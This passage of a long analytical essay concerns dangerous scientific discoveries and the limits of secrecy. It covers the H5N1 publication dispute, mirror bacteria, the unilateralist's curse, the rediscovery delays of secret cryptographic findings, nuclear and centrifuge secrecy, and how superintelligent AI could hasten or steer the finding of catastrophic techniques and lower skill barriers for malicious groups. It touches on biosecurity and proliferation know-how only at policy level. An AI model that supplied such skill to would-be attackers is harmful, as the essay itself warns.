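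Nobody found a way to share the details only with those who needed them. Many researchers and health officials had some claim to see them, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. American export rules also treated unpublished technical details more strictly than published research, so a partly secret paper would have been harder to share with foreign scientists than an open one. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication. The board met again in March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

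The attempt delayed publication of the details by less than a year. It failed even though conditions were much better than Szilard's, with two editors controlling the papers, the authors cooperating and governments taking part. The board's recommendation also made the papers far more famous.

Withholding worked better in a smaller case in 2013, when Californian scientists reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin would work against it. Government scientists later found that one did, and the sequence is now public. Only the sequence was secret, so other scientists could use the rest of the paper, and there was an obvious time to release it, once an antitoxin was known to work.

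David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta made a live horsepox virus from scratch, with money from an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine. Critics objected that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, a closely related virus eradicated in the 1970s. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper, though not necessarily for safety reasons. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after the journal's committee on dangerous research reviewed it.

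An author needs only one journal to accept a paper. If each journal has an 80 per cent chance of refusing it, and the journals decide independently, an author who tries five has a 67 per cent chance of getting it published.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses the same one. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

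On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for nobody to create a mirror organism, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. They published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

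The scientists first discussed the problem mostly in small private meetings. Publishing let them avoid the problem Szilard had faced, that nobody will stop without being given a reason. They could give the reason because it was not a usable recipe. They estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take heavy investment. Publishing the same report would have been reckless if a graduate student could have made one in a month.

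Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, so it is uncertain whether they would be as dangerous as the authors fear. They would find fewer nutrients they could use than ordinary bacteria do. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government science advisers have also pointed out that the reversed molecules that help a bacterium evade immunity might make it worse at infecting cells.

Since then, funders and governments have begun to act. ECOticias reports that the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which might lead to regulation.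 In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. That same month the research organization RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from making one, and specialists met again in Singapore in September.

Scientists disagree mainly about how much research related to mirror life to stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but they are also steps towards a whole mirror-image organism. According to *Mirror Life* (2025), the chemist Ting Zhu discussed in *Nature* in September 2025 whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

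It isn't clear whether everyone has stopped working towards mirror bacteria, and no inspectors check. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued the warning say they don't believe anyone is now trying to create them. The WHO (2026) stated in February that scientists had begun early work towards them. Both statements could be true if early work doesn't count as trying to create the bacteria.

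According to an opinion piece in Mint, five conditions made the restraint possible: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the community was small, no state's standing depended on getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. One case can't establish the article's claim that all five were necessary, but the list does fit the failure of 1939, when Joliot wanted money for nuclear power and physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was possible. The list omits another advantage the mirror-life scientists had, which is that none of them had a finished organism to report, so none had to give up a discovery.

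### Why publication tends to win

Scientists get credit for being first, but Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who lose a race to publish still receive most of the citations they would have had if they had won. A scientist who stays silent receives none, and may then see somebody else publish the same result. Scientists could protect their claim to a discovery by recording the date of a secret paper, as Weisskopf and Breit proposed, but that only works if someone eventually releases the paper, and a recipe for ruin might have to stay secret for ever.

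Openness also does a lot of good. Other laboratories could quickly refute cold fusion because Fleischmann and Pons had announced it. Influenza researchers argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild bird flu. A scientist can usually name the benefits of her paper, which may arrive within a year or two, but the harm depends on what an unknown person might do with it.

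Scientists would publish too often even if they cared nothing for credit. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each has to guess whether acting would do good. If it wouldn't, the action will still be taken if even one person guesses wrong, which is more likely in a larger group. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

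Suppose ten teams have the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the ten laboratories in 1939. With 20 teams, it is 88 per cent. To keep the overall chance to 5 per cent with ten teams, each team's chance would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

Honest mistakes alone could produce the 10 per cent. Let *h* be the harm that publication would really do, and suppose that each team's estimate is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. A team publishes if it mistakenly estimates that the benefits are greater than the harm. The chance of that is

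p = 1 − Φ(h/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. When the harm is 1.28 times the standard deviation, *p* is 10 per cent and the chance that someone in ten teams publishes is 65 per cent. When the harm is three times the standard deviation, *p* falls to 0.13 per cent and the chance for ten teams to 1.3 per cent.

The curse is therefore worst for findings like the H5N1 papers, about which well-informed people disagree. It should be much weaker for a recipe that any competent reader would recognize as ruinous, if the discoverers mean well. That makes the easy nukes scenario somewhat less worrying, but not if a discoverer cares more about fame than safety or belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

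The model's 65 per cent chance of publication also depends on the teams making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same training and evidence, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance falls towards 10 per cent.

The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that people counter the curse by being reluctant to act when others in the same position hold back. One way to apply this is a majority vote. If ten teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of favouring publication, the chance that at least six do is about 1 in 7,000. But teams can vote only if they know about one another, and a team that looks for others with the same secret may reveal it.

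*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The objection is fair against conformity as a general rule for science, which depends on people who ignore the consensus. It is weaker for recipes for ruin, because people can usually correct a mistaken theory but can't make everyone forget a recipe.

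### The rules now

Since President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985, American policy has been to keep the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the policy is to classify the research. Classification works best when officials can see the danger before the research starts, which they could not have done with the mousepox experiment.

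Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret if disclosure would harm national security. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. They apply only to people who seek a patent, as Szilard did, and scientists can publish without applying for one.

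Each journal decides for itself whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. In 2003 a group of leading editors agreed that they should change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. Some publishers have committees to assess this risk, but they rarely reject a paper because of it, and a rejected author can post the paper online or submit it to another journal.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent properties that make it more harmful. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that replaced a 2024 policy on oversight of such research. Federal agencies may no longer fund work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to achieve any of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible and bringing back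 an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and reads it as a ban on repeating either the H5N1 experiments or the reconstruction of the 1918 virus.

A single independent board will review borderline proposals. Scientists who unexpectedly get a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, which would cover an accident like the mousepox virus. Those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, is keeping suspended projects on hold until it has written its own detailed requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

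The policy controls publication much less. It lists information hazards among the possible harms and requires universities not to release information that would compromise national security, but it only suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for risky papers. Officials have put nearly all the controls at the start of the research, which is sensible given how little they achieved with the finished H5N1 papers. Of the four links, the policy is meant to make discovery less likely, and it does little to stop publication.

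The funding ban also leaves large gaps. Purely computational work remains legal and fundable in most cases, even when it produces designs for new agents. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded research. The horsepox team worked in Canada with a company's money, so the ban would probably not have stopped them.

Scientists who disagree about the risks of high-risk pathogen research have criticized the new US policy on it. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, who thinks agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly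 and is treatable.

### The cases nobody hears about

The table is a biased sample because it includes only cases that became public. Historians would have no record of a biologist who found something terrible, told nobody and moved to other research. In nine of the eleven cases, or 82 per cent, scientists published what they had, while Taylor and the botulinum group withheld an essential part. If outsiders hear about every published finding but only one in ten withheld findings, the two known cases would represent 20 withheld findings, and scientists would have published 9 out of 29, or 31 per cent. If outsiders hear about half of the withheld findings, the figure is 69 per cent.

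The table also has a smaller bias in the other direction. McMillan and Abelson published the discovery of element 93 without seeing its relevance to bombs, and historians noticed the connection only because somebody built the bombs. Other scientists may have published dangerous results whose importance nobody has yet recognized, and the table omits those too.

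## How long does a withheld discovery stay unknown?

A scientist who withholds a finding can't stop other people from making it too, which is why Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". How well it works as a stopgap depends on the rediscovery delay, the time between a secret discovery and its independent discovery by someone else. We can measure this delay only in the unusual cases where the people who kept the secret later revealed it and produced dated documents. The best cases come from cryptography, because governments have long employed mathematicians to work in secret on problems that academics also study in public.

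### Two secrets in cryptography

In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of secret keys that their coded messages required. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for a way to do without shared keys because everyone thought it was impossible. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report on secure speech. In that scheme the listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so the two speakers need no shared secret. One night Ellis wondered whether the recipient of a written message could take part in the encryption in a similar way. He proved in a few minutes that this was possible in theory, and his report is dated January 1970.

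Ellis had discovered public-key cryptography, but GCHQ had no practical method until November 1973, when his colleague Clifford Cocks thought of using prime numbers. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out the product, *N*. Anyone can then encrypt a message *M* by raising it to the power *N*, dividing by *N* and sending the remainder. The recipient uses the two primes to decrypt it, and nobody knows a fast way to find them from a large enough product.

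In America, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea at a conference in June 1976. They did not know about GCHQ's work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published nearly the same method as Cocks's in April 1977. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, two decades after the technique became public. In 1998, Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed the agency's claims. Diffie accepted them too, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

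The other secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the American government adopted in 1977. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. DES combines each message with the secret key by an operation, written ⊕, that marks where two strings of bits differ. For two pieces of text *a* and *b* and a piece of key *k*,

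(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the key drops out of the comparison. The attacker can follow the difference some way into the cipher without knowing the key, and the way it changes eventually gives the key away.

Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and built the cipher to resist it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, the team kept its design reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage over other countries. Biham and Shamir first described it publicly in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990).

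| Finding | Secret discovery | Open publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A way for two people to agree on a key in public | August 1976 on paper, but conceived much earlier | November 1976 | 3 months on paper |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years |

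These secrets came from the same field in the same decade, but differential cryptanalysis stayed secret several times longer than the others. Public-key cryptography solved a problem that many people outside government were starting to have, as businesses and universities connected their computers. Differential cryptanalysis was useful mainly to people who break ciphers, and few of them worked in the open. When IBM submitted DES, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse it, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. A public community of code-breakers had to form first, and parts of the technique then became public within a few years of each other. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, the year Biham and Shamir began their work.

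Publication also speeds up the work that follows. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method. Academics took ten months to find one after Diffie and Hellman's talk, and they invented a family of schemes that GCHQ had not thought of, though these turned out to be weak. A single comparison proves little, but it suggests that the first step is most worth hiding, because many people will start working on the second once they hear of the first.

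Excluding the third row, where the date of discovery is uncertain, there were three rediscoveries in about 25.8 years of secrecy. This gives a rough estimate of 11.6 per cent for the hazard rate, the yearly chance that somebody rediscovers a secret. At that rate, a secret has a 31 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

The estimate almost certainly understates how long secrets last, because it leaves out any secret that nobody has yet rediscovered or revealed. If one more secret of the same kind has lasted 50 years without anyone rediscovering it, the rate falls to 3 in 75.8 years, or 4 per cent a year, and the chance of lasting ten years rises to 67 per cent. Such secrets may well exist. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, report that Coppersmith refused to say whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew.

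### Bomb designs

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how well secrecy protected the design of the atomic bomb. It recruited a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secret information, and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily one more country could build nuclear weapons. By 1967 the physicists had produced a design that experts at the laboratory considered credible.

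They had advantages that Szilard lacked in 1939. Everyone knew by then that atomic bombs work, and governments had released a great deal of nuclear physics for civilian use. The laboratory's staff also worked out for them the results their proposed tests would have given. The experiment is good evidence that keeping designs secret was a weak barrier by the 1960s, but it doesn't show how long the possibility of a bomb could have stayed hidden.

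The working principle of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret from the public for much longer than from rival governments. American scientists discovered it in 1951, and the Soviet Union tested its own version less than five years later. The journalist Howard Morland pieced the principle together from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* printed his account in November 1979, 28 years after the discovery. By suing, the government had delayed publication by about half a year but had also confirmed that Morland was roughly right.

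In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Morland argued that secrecy let a few designated experts shut everyone else out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He was not trying to help anyone build a bomb, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has used his article to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and every atomic bomb needs material that is very hard to make.

### Centrifuges

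Most countries that make this material now use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium as a gas to separate its isotopes. Much of the early research was open. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union until 1956. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that he realized how advanced his Soviet team's designs were at a conference a year later, and then patented the technology. He then repeated the work at the University of Virginia and described it in unclassified reports. In 1960 the American government persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, but anyone could already read about the basic machine.

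Governments have since relied heavily on export controls, which restrict the sale of parts and equipment. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that these controls can't stop a determined state. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with what a centrifuge requires. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that have built enrichment plants did so without outside help.

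Kemp thinks controls have some value. They force a state to develop the technology and fix its mistakes on its own, and they can keep it from building the best machines. But he thinks lasting protection has to come from politics. Most of the states that could build nuclear weapons, including Italy and Sweden, have chosen not to, and he wants governments to address the fears and ambitions that lead others to try.

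Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, is more positive about the spread of centrifuges. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* re-examines the case that people usually cite as the worst failure of control, and calls its net effect "a nonproliferation success". The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco in the 1970s and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two on average. Khan's customers all bought the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies track them, and Libya never got a working programme.

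North Korea fits Montgomery's argument poorly, because it chose a better design and learned to make the parts itself. In 2013 Kemp and Joshua Pollack concluded that export controls on North Korea had probably reached the limit of their effectiveness. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington disputed this and pointed to Chinese support for the programme, according to AFP's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report* (2013). If the institute was right, controls could still do more, because China was not applying them fully.

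Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a capable state can eventually succeed and that obstacles slow it down. Kemp stresses the eventual success, while Montgomery stresses that years of delay gave other governments time to notice and bargain. Bargaining is of no use against the apocalyptic residual, because a government can offer a rival state a security guarantee but has nothing to offer someone who wants to destroy civilization.

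### Knowledge, materials and skill

In the conversations with John McPhee that Nielsen quotes, Ted Taylor treated plutonium as the only ingredient of a crude bomb that was really hard to get. He may have been too pessimistic, but the general principles of the atomic bomb have been public since 1945. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. The scarcity of the material, which governments guard, can mostly explain that record, whereas secrecy about the design can't.

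Almost anyone who knows the prime-number method of encryption can use it, because it requires only a computer. A recipe for ruin would be similar, since it is by definition simple to carry out. The world's survival after the Smyth Report and Morland's article is therefore little reassurance, because readers of both still lacked the material for a bomb.

The most dangerous discovery in nuclear physics would therefore be an easier way to produce fissile material rather than a better bomb design. Bostrom thinks any technique that produces it with less energy or a smaller plant would weaken the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, so he would discourage research on laser enrichment. Such a technique could look like a modest industrial improvement, and its inventors might publish it without hesitation.

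Another barrier is tacit knowledge, which people can learn only by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. Montgomery argues that weapons programmes depend on a good deal of it. Khan's plans did not include the reasons Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials and dimensions, so his staff could not easily tell which details mattered. Tacit knowledge matters in biology too. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed.

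Even after a discovery is published, the need for skill can give the world extra time. Bostrom suggests that a black ball might at first be so hard to use that only specialists in certain laboratories could manage it, perhaps for several years, and that employers could screen those people more carefully during that time. But a researcher writes in a letter in Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders* that a state that wants the skill badly enough will find a way to acquire it. Skill also becomes less necessary as manufacturers build it into their machines and kits. Bostrom is suspicious of new biotechnology tools because they let amateurs do what once took a professional laboratory.

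### What ten years of secrecy is worth

A delay helps most if somebody uses it to prepare. Suppose protection against some discovery takes 12 years of work, and the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent a year while the discovery is public and the protection isn't ready. The table compares four possibilities, assuming nobody misuses the discovery while it is secret.

| Secrecy | Work on protection meanwhile | Years of exposure | Chance of disaster |
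|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 46% |
| Ten years | At full speed | 2 | 10% |
| Ten years | At half speed | 7 | 30% |
| Ten years | None | 12, but ten years later | 46% |

The numbers are invented, and it may be too optimistic to assume that secret research moves at half the speed of open research. Only a few people can work on a secret problem. If secret work were as slow as GCHQ's was compared with the academics', ten years of it would achieve about as much as two years of open research. The chance of disaster would then be about 40 per cent, hardly lower than with no secrecy.

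The IBM team used its secret to protect DES without telling anyone why, because it only had to choose the right components for the cipher. Sixteen years later, DES still held up well. In the best attack of the early 1990s, the attacker had to choose more than a hundred trillion messages and get someone else to encrypt them, which made the attack useless in practice.

Other designers had no such warning. Biham and Shamir could apply their attack to versions of at least five other ciphers, including the Japanese one that den Boer had broken. If a hostile intelligence agency had found the technique in 1980, anyone who used a badly designed cipher would have been exposed without knowing it. The silence also did a smaller harm. IBM wouldn't explain the design choices that had made DES stronger, so many people suspected that it contained a hidden weakness.

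Ten years of secrecy therefore helps most when a few people can put the protection in place without explaining why, and when few others are likely to make the discovery. It helps much less when protection depends on thousands of people knowing what the threat is. Doctors can't look out for a disease they haven't been told about, and companies are unlikely to develop a vaccine against it. A government could still pay for general measures, such as better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks, without naming the threat.

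Protection against some discoveries may never be possible. Secrecy would then only postpone the disaster, but a ten-year delay would still give eight billion people up to ten more years of life each.

Scientists sometimes defend dangerous research by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom answers that if their work didn't bring the discovery forward, it would be a waste of time and money. Even a short delay can be valuable. In the example above, keeping the discovery secret for one month while working at full speed on protection lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.23 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation, that month would save nearly three million lives on average.

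## What would a superintelligent research system find that people would not?

In his 2025 essay on existential risk, Nielsen argues that a superintelligence would speed science up so much that it might quickly uncover recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never have discovered. He agrees with an imagined sceptic that people who fear such recipes are really afraid of scientific ingenuity put to destructive use, rather than of superintelligence. Whether dangerous capabilities are waiting to be discovered is a question about the universe, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone ever built a computer.

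Nielsen applies the sceptic's point to people as well as machines. Some propose that people keep up with AI by improving their brains with implants or genetic engineering. He thinks this would probably make recipes for ruin more likely, because cleverer people would also discover more.

Nielsen's answer to the sceptic covers both a recipe that people would have needed centuries to find and one they would never have found. Superintelligence brings the first discovery forward and makes the second possible. Nielsen doesn't estimate how likely either case is. He also expects superintelligence to reduce the skill that users need, and in his 2026 essay he argues that it matters a great deal which technologies people choose to look for. Of these four effects, only the earlier date fits comfortably with the view that the discovery would come anyway.

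| What a superintelligence might do | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|
| Find a recipe sooner | Yes, but later |
| Find a recipe beyond human reach | No |
| Let unskilled people do what only experts can do now | Partly, because ordinary technology also reduces the skill people need |
| Search where people would not have looked | No, and its owners could also steer it away from danger |

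### Finding it sooner

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of fission from the first atomic test. The 17 months that physicists took to organize their censorship would have shrunk to about seven weeks.

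MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would not speed up along with technology, so history would not simply be the same but faster. Szilard's colleagues would still have needed days to argue and weeks to change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the century's technology arriving on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Secrets would also last less time. Based on the cases from cryptography, a secret has roughly a 31 per cent chance of surviving for ten years. If outsiders did research ten times as fast, a secret would have the same chance of surviving for one year.

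Even if superintelligence changes only the date of a discovery, that changes how much time people have to respond. The outcome could therefore differ even if people would have made the discovery anyway.

### Finding what people never would

Nobody can give an example of a recipe for mass destruction that only a superintelligence could find. As Nielsen observed in 2023, if people can describe a path to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence.

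The board game go offers a rough analogy. People had played it for more than two thousand years when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Master beat the best human players. Ke Jie, one of the strongest players ever, said that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of go. A large and talented community can evidently study something for centuries and miss a lot. But go has exact rules, so a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, whereas very little of science can be learned without checking ideas against the outside world.

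A better argument starts from the possibility that discoveries get harder to make. In the earlier example, people's yearly chance of finding a recipe halved every 13 years, so their chance of ever finding it was under 18 per cent. Suppose the yearly chance falls because each advance makes the next one harder. A machine that ran the same search ten times as fast would also use up the easier discoveries ten times as fast, so its chance of ever finding the recipe would still be under 18 per cent.

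The total chance of finding the recipe rises if research effort grows fast enough to keep up with the difficulty. Human effort can't do that forever, but in the cautious projection from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade. Even if growth were far slower, the yearly chance could rise instead of shrinking. Superintelligence would then determine whether anyone found the recipe, as well as when.

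Nielsen stresses that even a superintelligence would fall far short of his all-knowing oracle. Some problems have answers that are easy to check but extremely hard to find, and a superintelligence might not find them either. He allows that it might speed up science enormously without finding recipes for ruin in the foreseeable future. He thinks it would find them, but says this is only an intuition.

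### Needing less skill

Suppose that the apocalyptic residual has 8,000 members, in line with Bostrom's guess, and that one in 10,000 of them has the skill to carry out some dangerous procedure. On average, fewer than one member could do it. If expert advice from a machine raises the share to one in 100, about 80 could, and the world becomes much more dangerous without any new discovery.

The invented numbers probably overstate the risk at the start, because people who want to end the world are, as Nielsen notes, often mentally ill and not very competent. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception, with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Nielsen worries about superintelligence partly because it could give such groups the competence most of them lack.

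Nielsen argues that AI would help even though the scientific literature is already online, because much of what an outstanding scientist does is put together knowledge from that literature. But this argument covers only written knowledge. A lack of practical skill had a lot to do with the failures of Aum Shinrikyo and the struggles of Khan's customers. A machine can supply that skill only if it can explain what a person's hands should do, or can use robots instead.

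Ordinary progress also removes skill barriers, so those who think disaster would come anyway can fairly argue that superintelligence only speeds up their removal. But superintelligence could make a discovery and remove the skill barrier to using it at the same time, whereas in the past specialists have often had a technique to themselves for years.

A superintelligent research system could even turn existing knowledge into recipes for ruin. A procedure that takes a team of specialists isn't a recipe for ruin, because few people can follow it, but it becomes one if a machine can guide anyone through every step.

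### Looking somewhere else

Human scientists have little reason to search for an easy way to destroy civilization, which gives the world some protection. In the Poisson model of discovery, a recipe in a neglected field with an average of 0.1 finders per century has a 90 per cent chance of staying unknown for that century. If somebody directs 30 times as much effort at the field, the average rises to three and the chance falls to 5 per cent.

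Today, anyone who wanted that much extra effort would have to recruit a community of scientists, some of whom would ask questions or refuse. Nielsen points out that whoever can make one artificial mind of von Neumann's ability can make a million, and run each a thousand times faster. One person with access to such a system could order a search that no community of scientists would agree to.

The owners of a superintelligence could also have it search for vaccines and forbid it from researching anything resembling a weapon. If almost all possible technologies will never exist, as Nielsen believes, then where people choose to search helps determine which ones do. Of the four effects, this is the hardest to reconcile with inevitable discovery. Bostrom could reply that general progress eventually makes every neglected route easy, but that would take a very long time, and a directed search may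 produce results sooner.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of how much faster research could go. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work on its own for weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

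Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that somebody clever enough to make the connections could make hundreds more such discoveries.

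The CRISPR example supports Amodei's case, but it is also worrying because it suggests that the facts behind an important technique can sit in the literature for decades. The same could be true of a ruinous technique. Amodei accepts that the benefits and dangers are connected. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on risk, he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says that this is the level of AI that makes him worry about civilization.

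But Amodei picks his examples from successes, as the collectors of multiple discoveries did. He doesn't count the ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory. He also runs a company that sells AI, and he calls his forecasts educated guesses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They estimate that the number of AI workers that AI companies can run grows about 25-fold each year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI matches all human research effort, which they think is likely within two decades, total research effort should therefore start to grow far faster.

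They calculate that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress in a decade. A simple sum gives almost the same answer. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, a hundred years of research add up to

(1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.04 ≈ 1,240

times the effort of the first year. If effort doubles every year, ten years add up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 times the first year's effort, which is not far short. The sum ignores the waste when many researchers work on the same problem at once, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes in its model.

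On their cautious projection, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which leaves plenty of room for error. They assume that slow experiments and scarce equipment multiply the effort required by ten, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

### What intelligence can't hurry

The weak point is that factor of ten, which is a guess. It also depends on the assumption that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, a million extra researchers will still have to wait a week.

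Suppose that a share *f* of a research project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and that AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table uses *s* = 100, the top of Amodei's range.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project | Time needed for 50 years of progress |
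|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 25 years |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 10 years |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 5 to 6 years |
| 1% | 50 times | 1 year |

Amodei's tenfold speed-up would therefore require waiting to take up less than about a tenth of the time, unless AI can also reduce the waiting. Amodei thinks it can, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments, can run many at once, and may invent a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals. He still doubts that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

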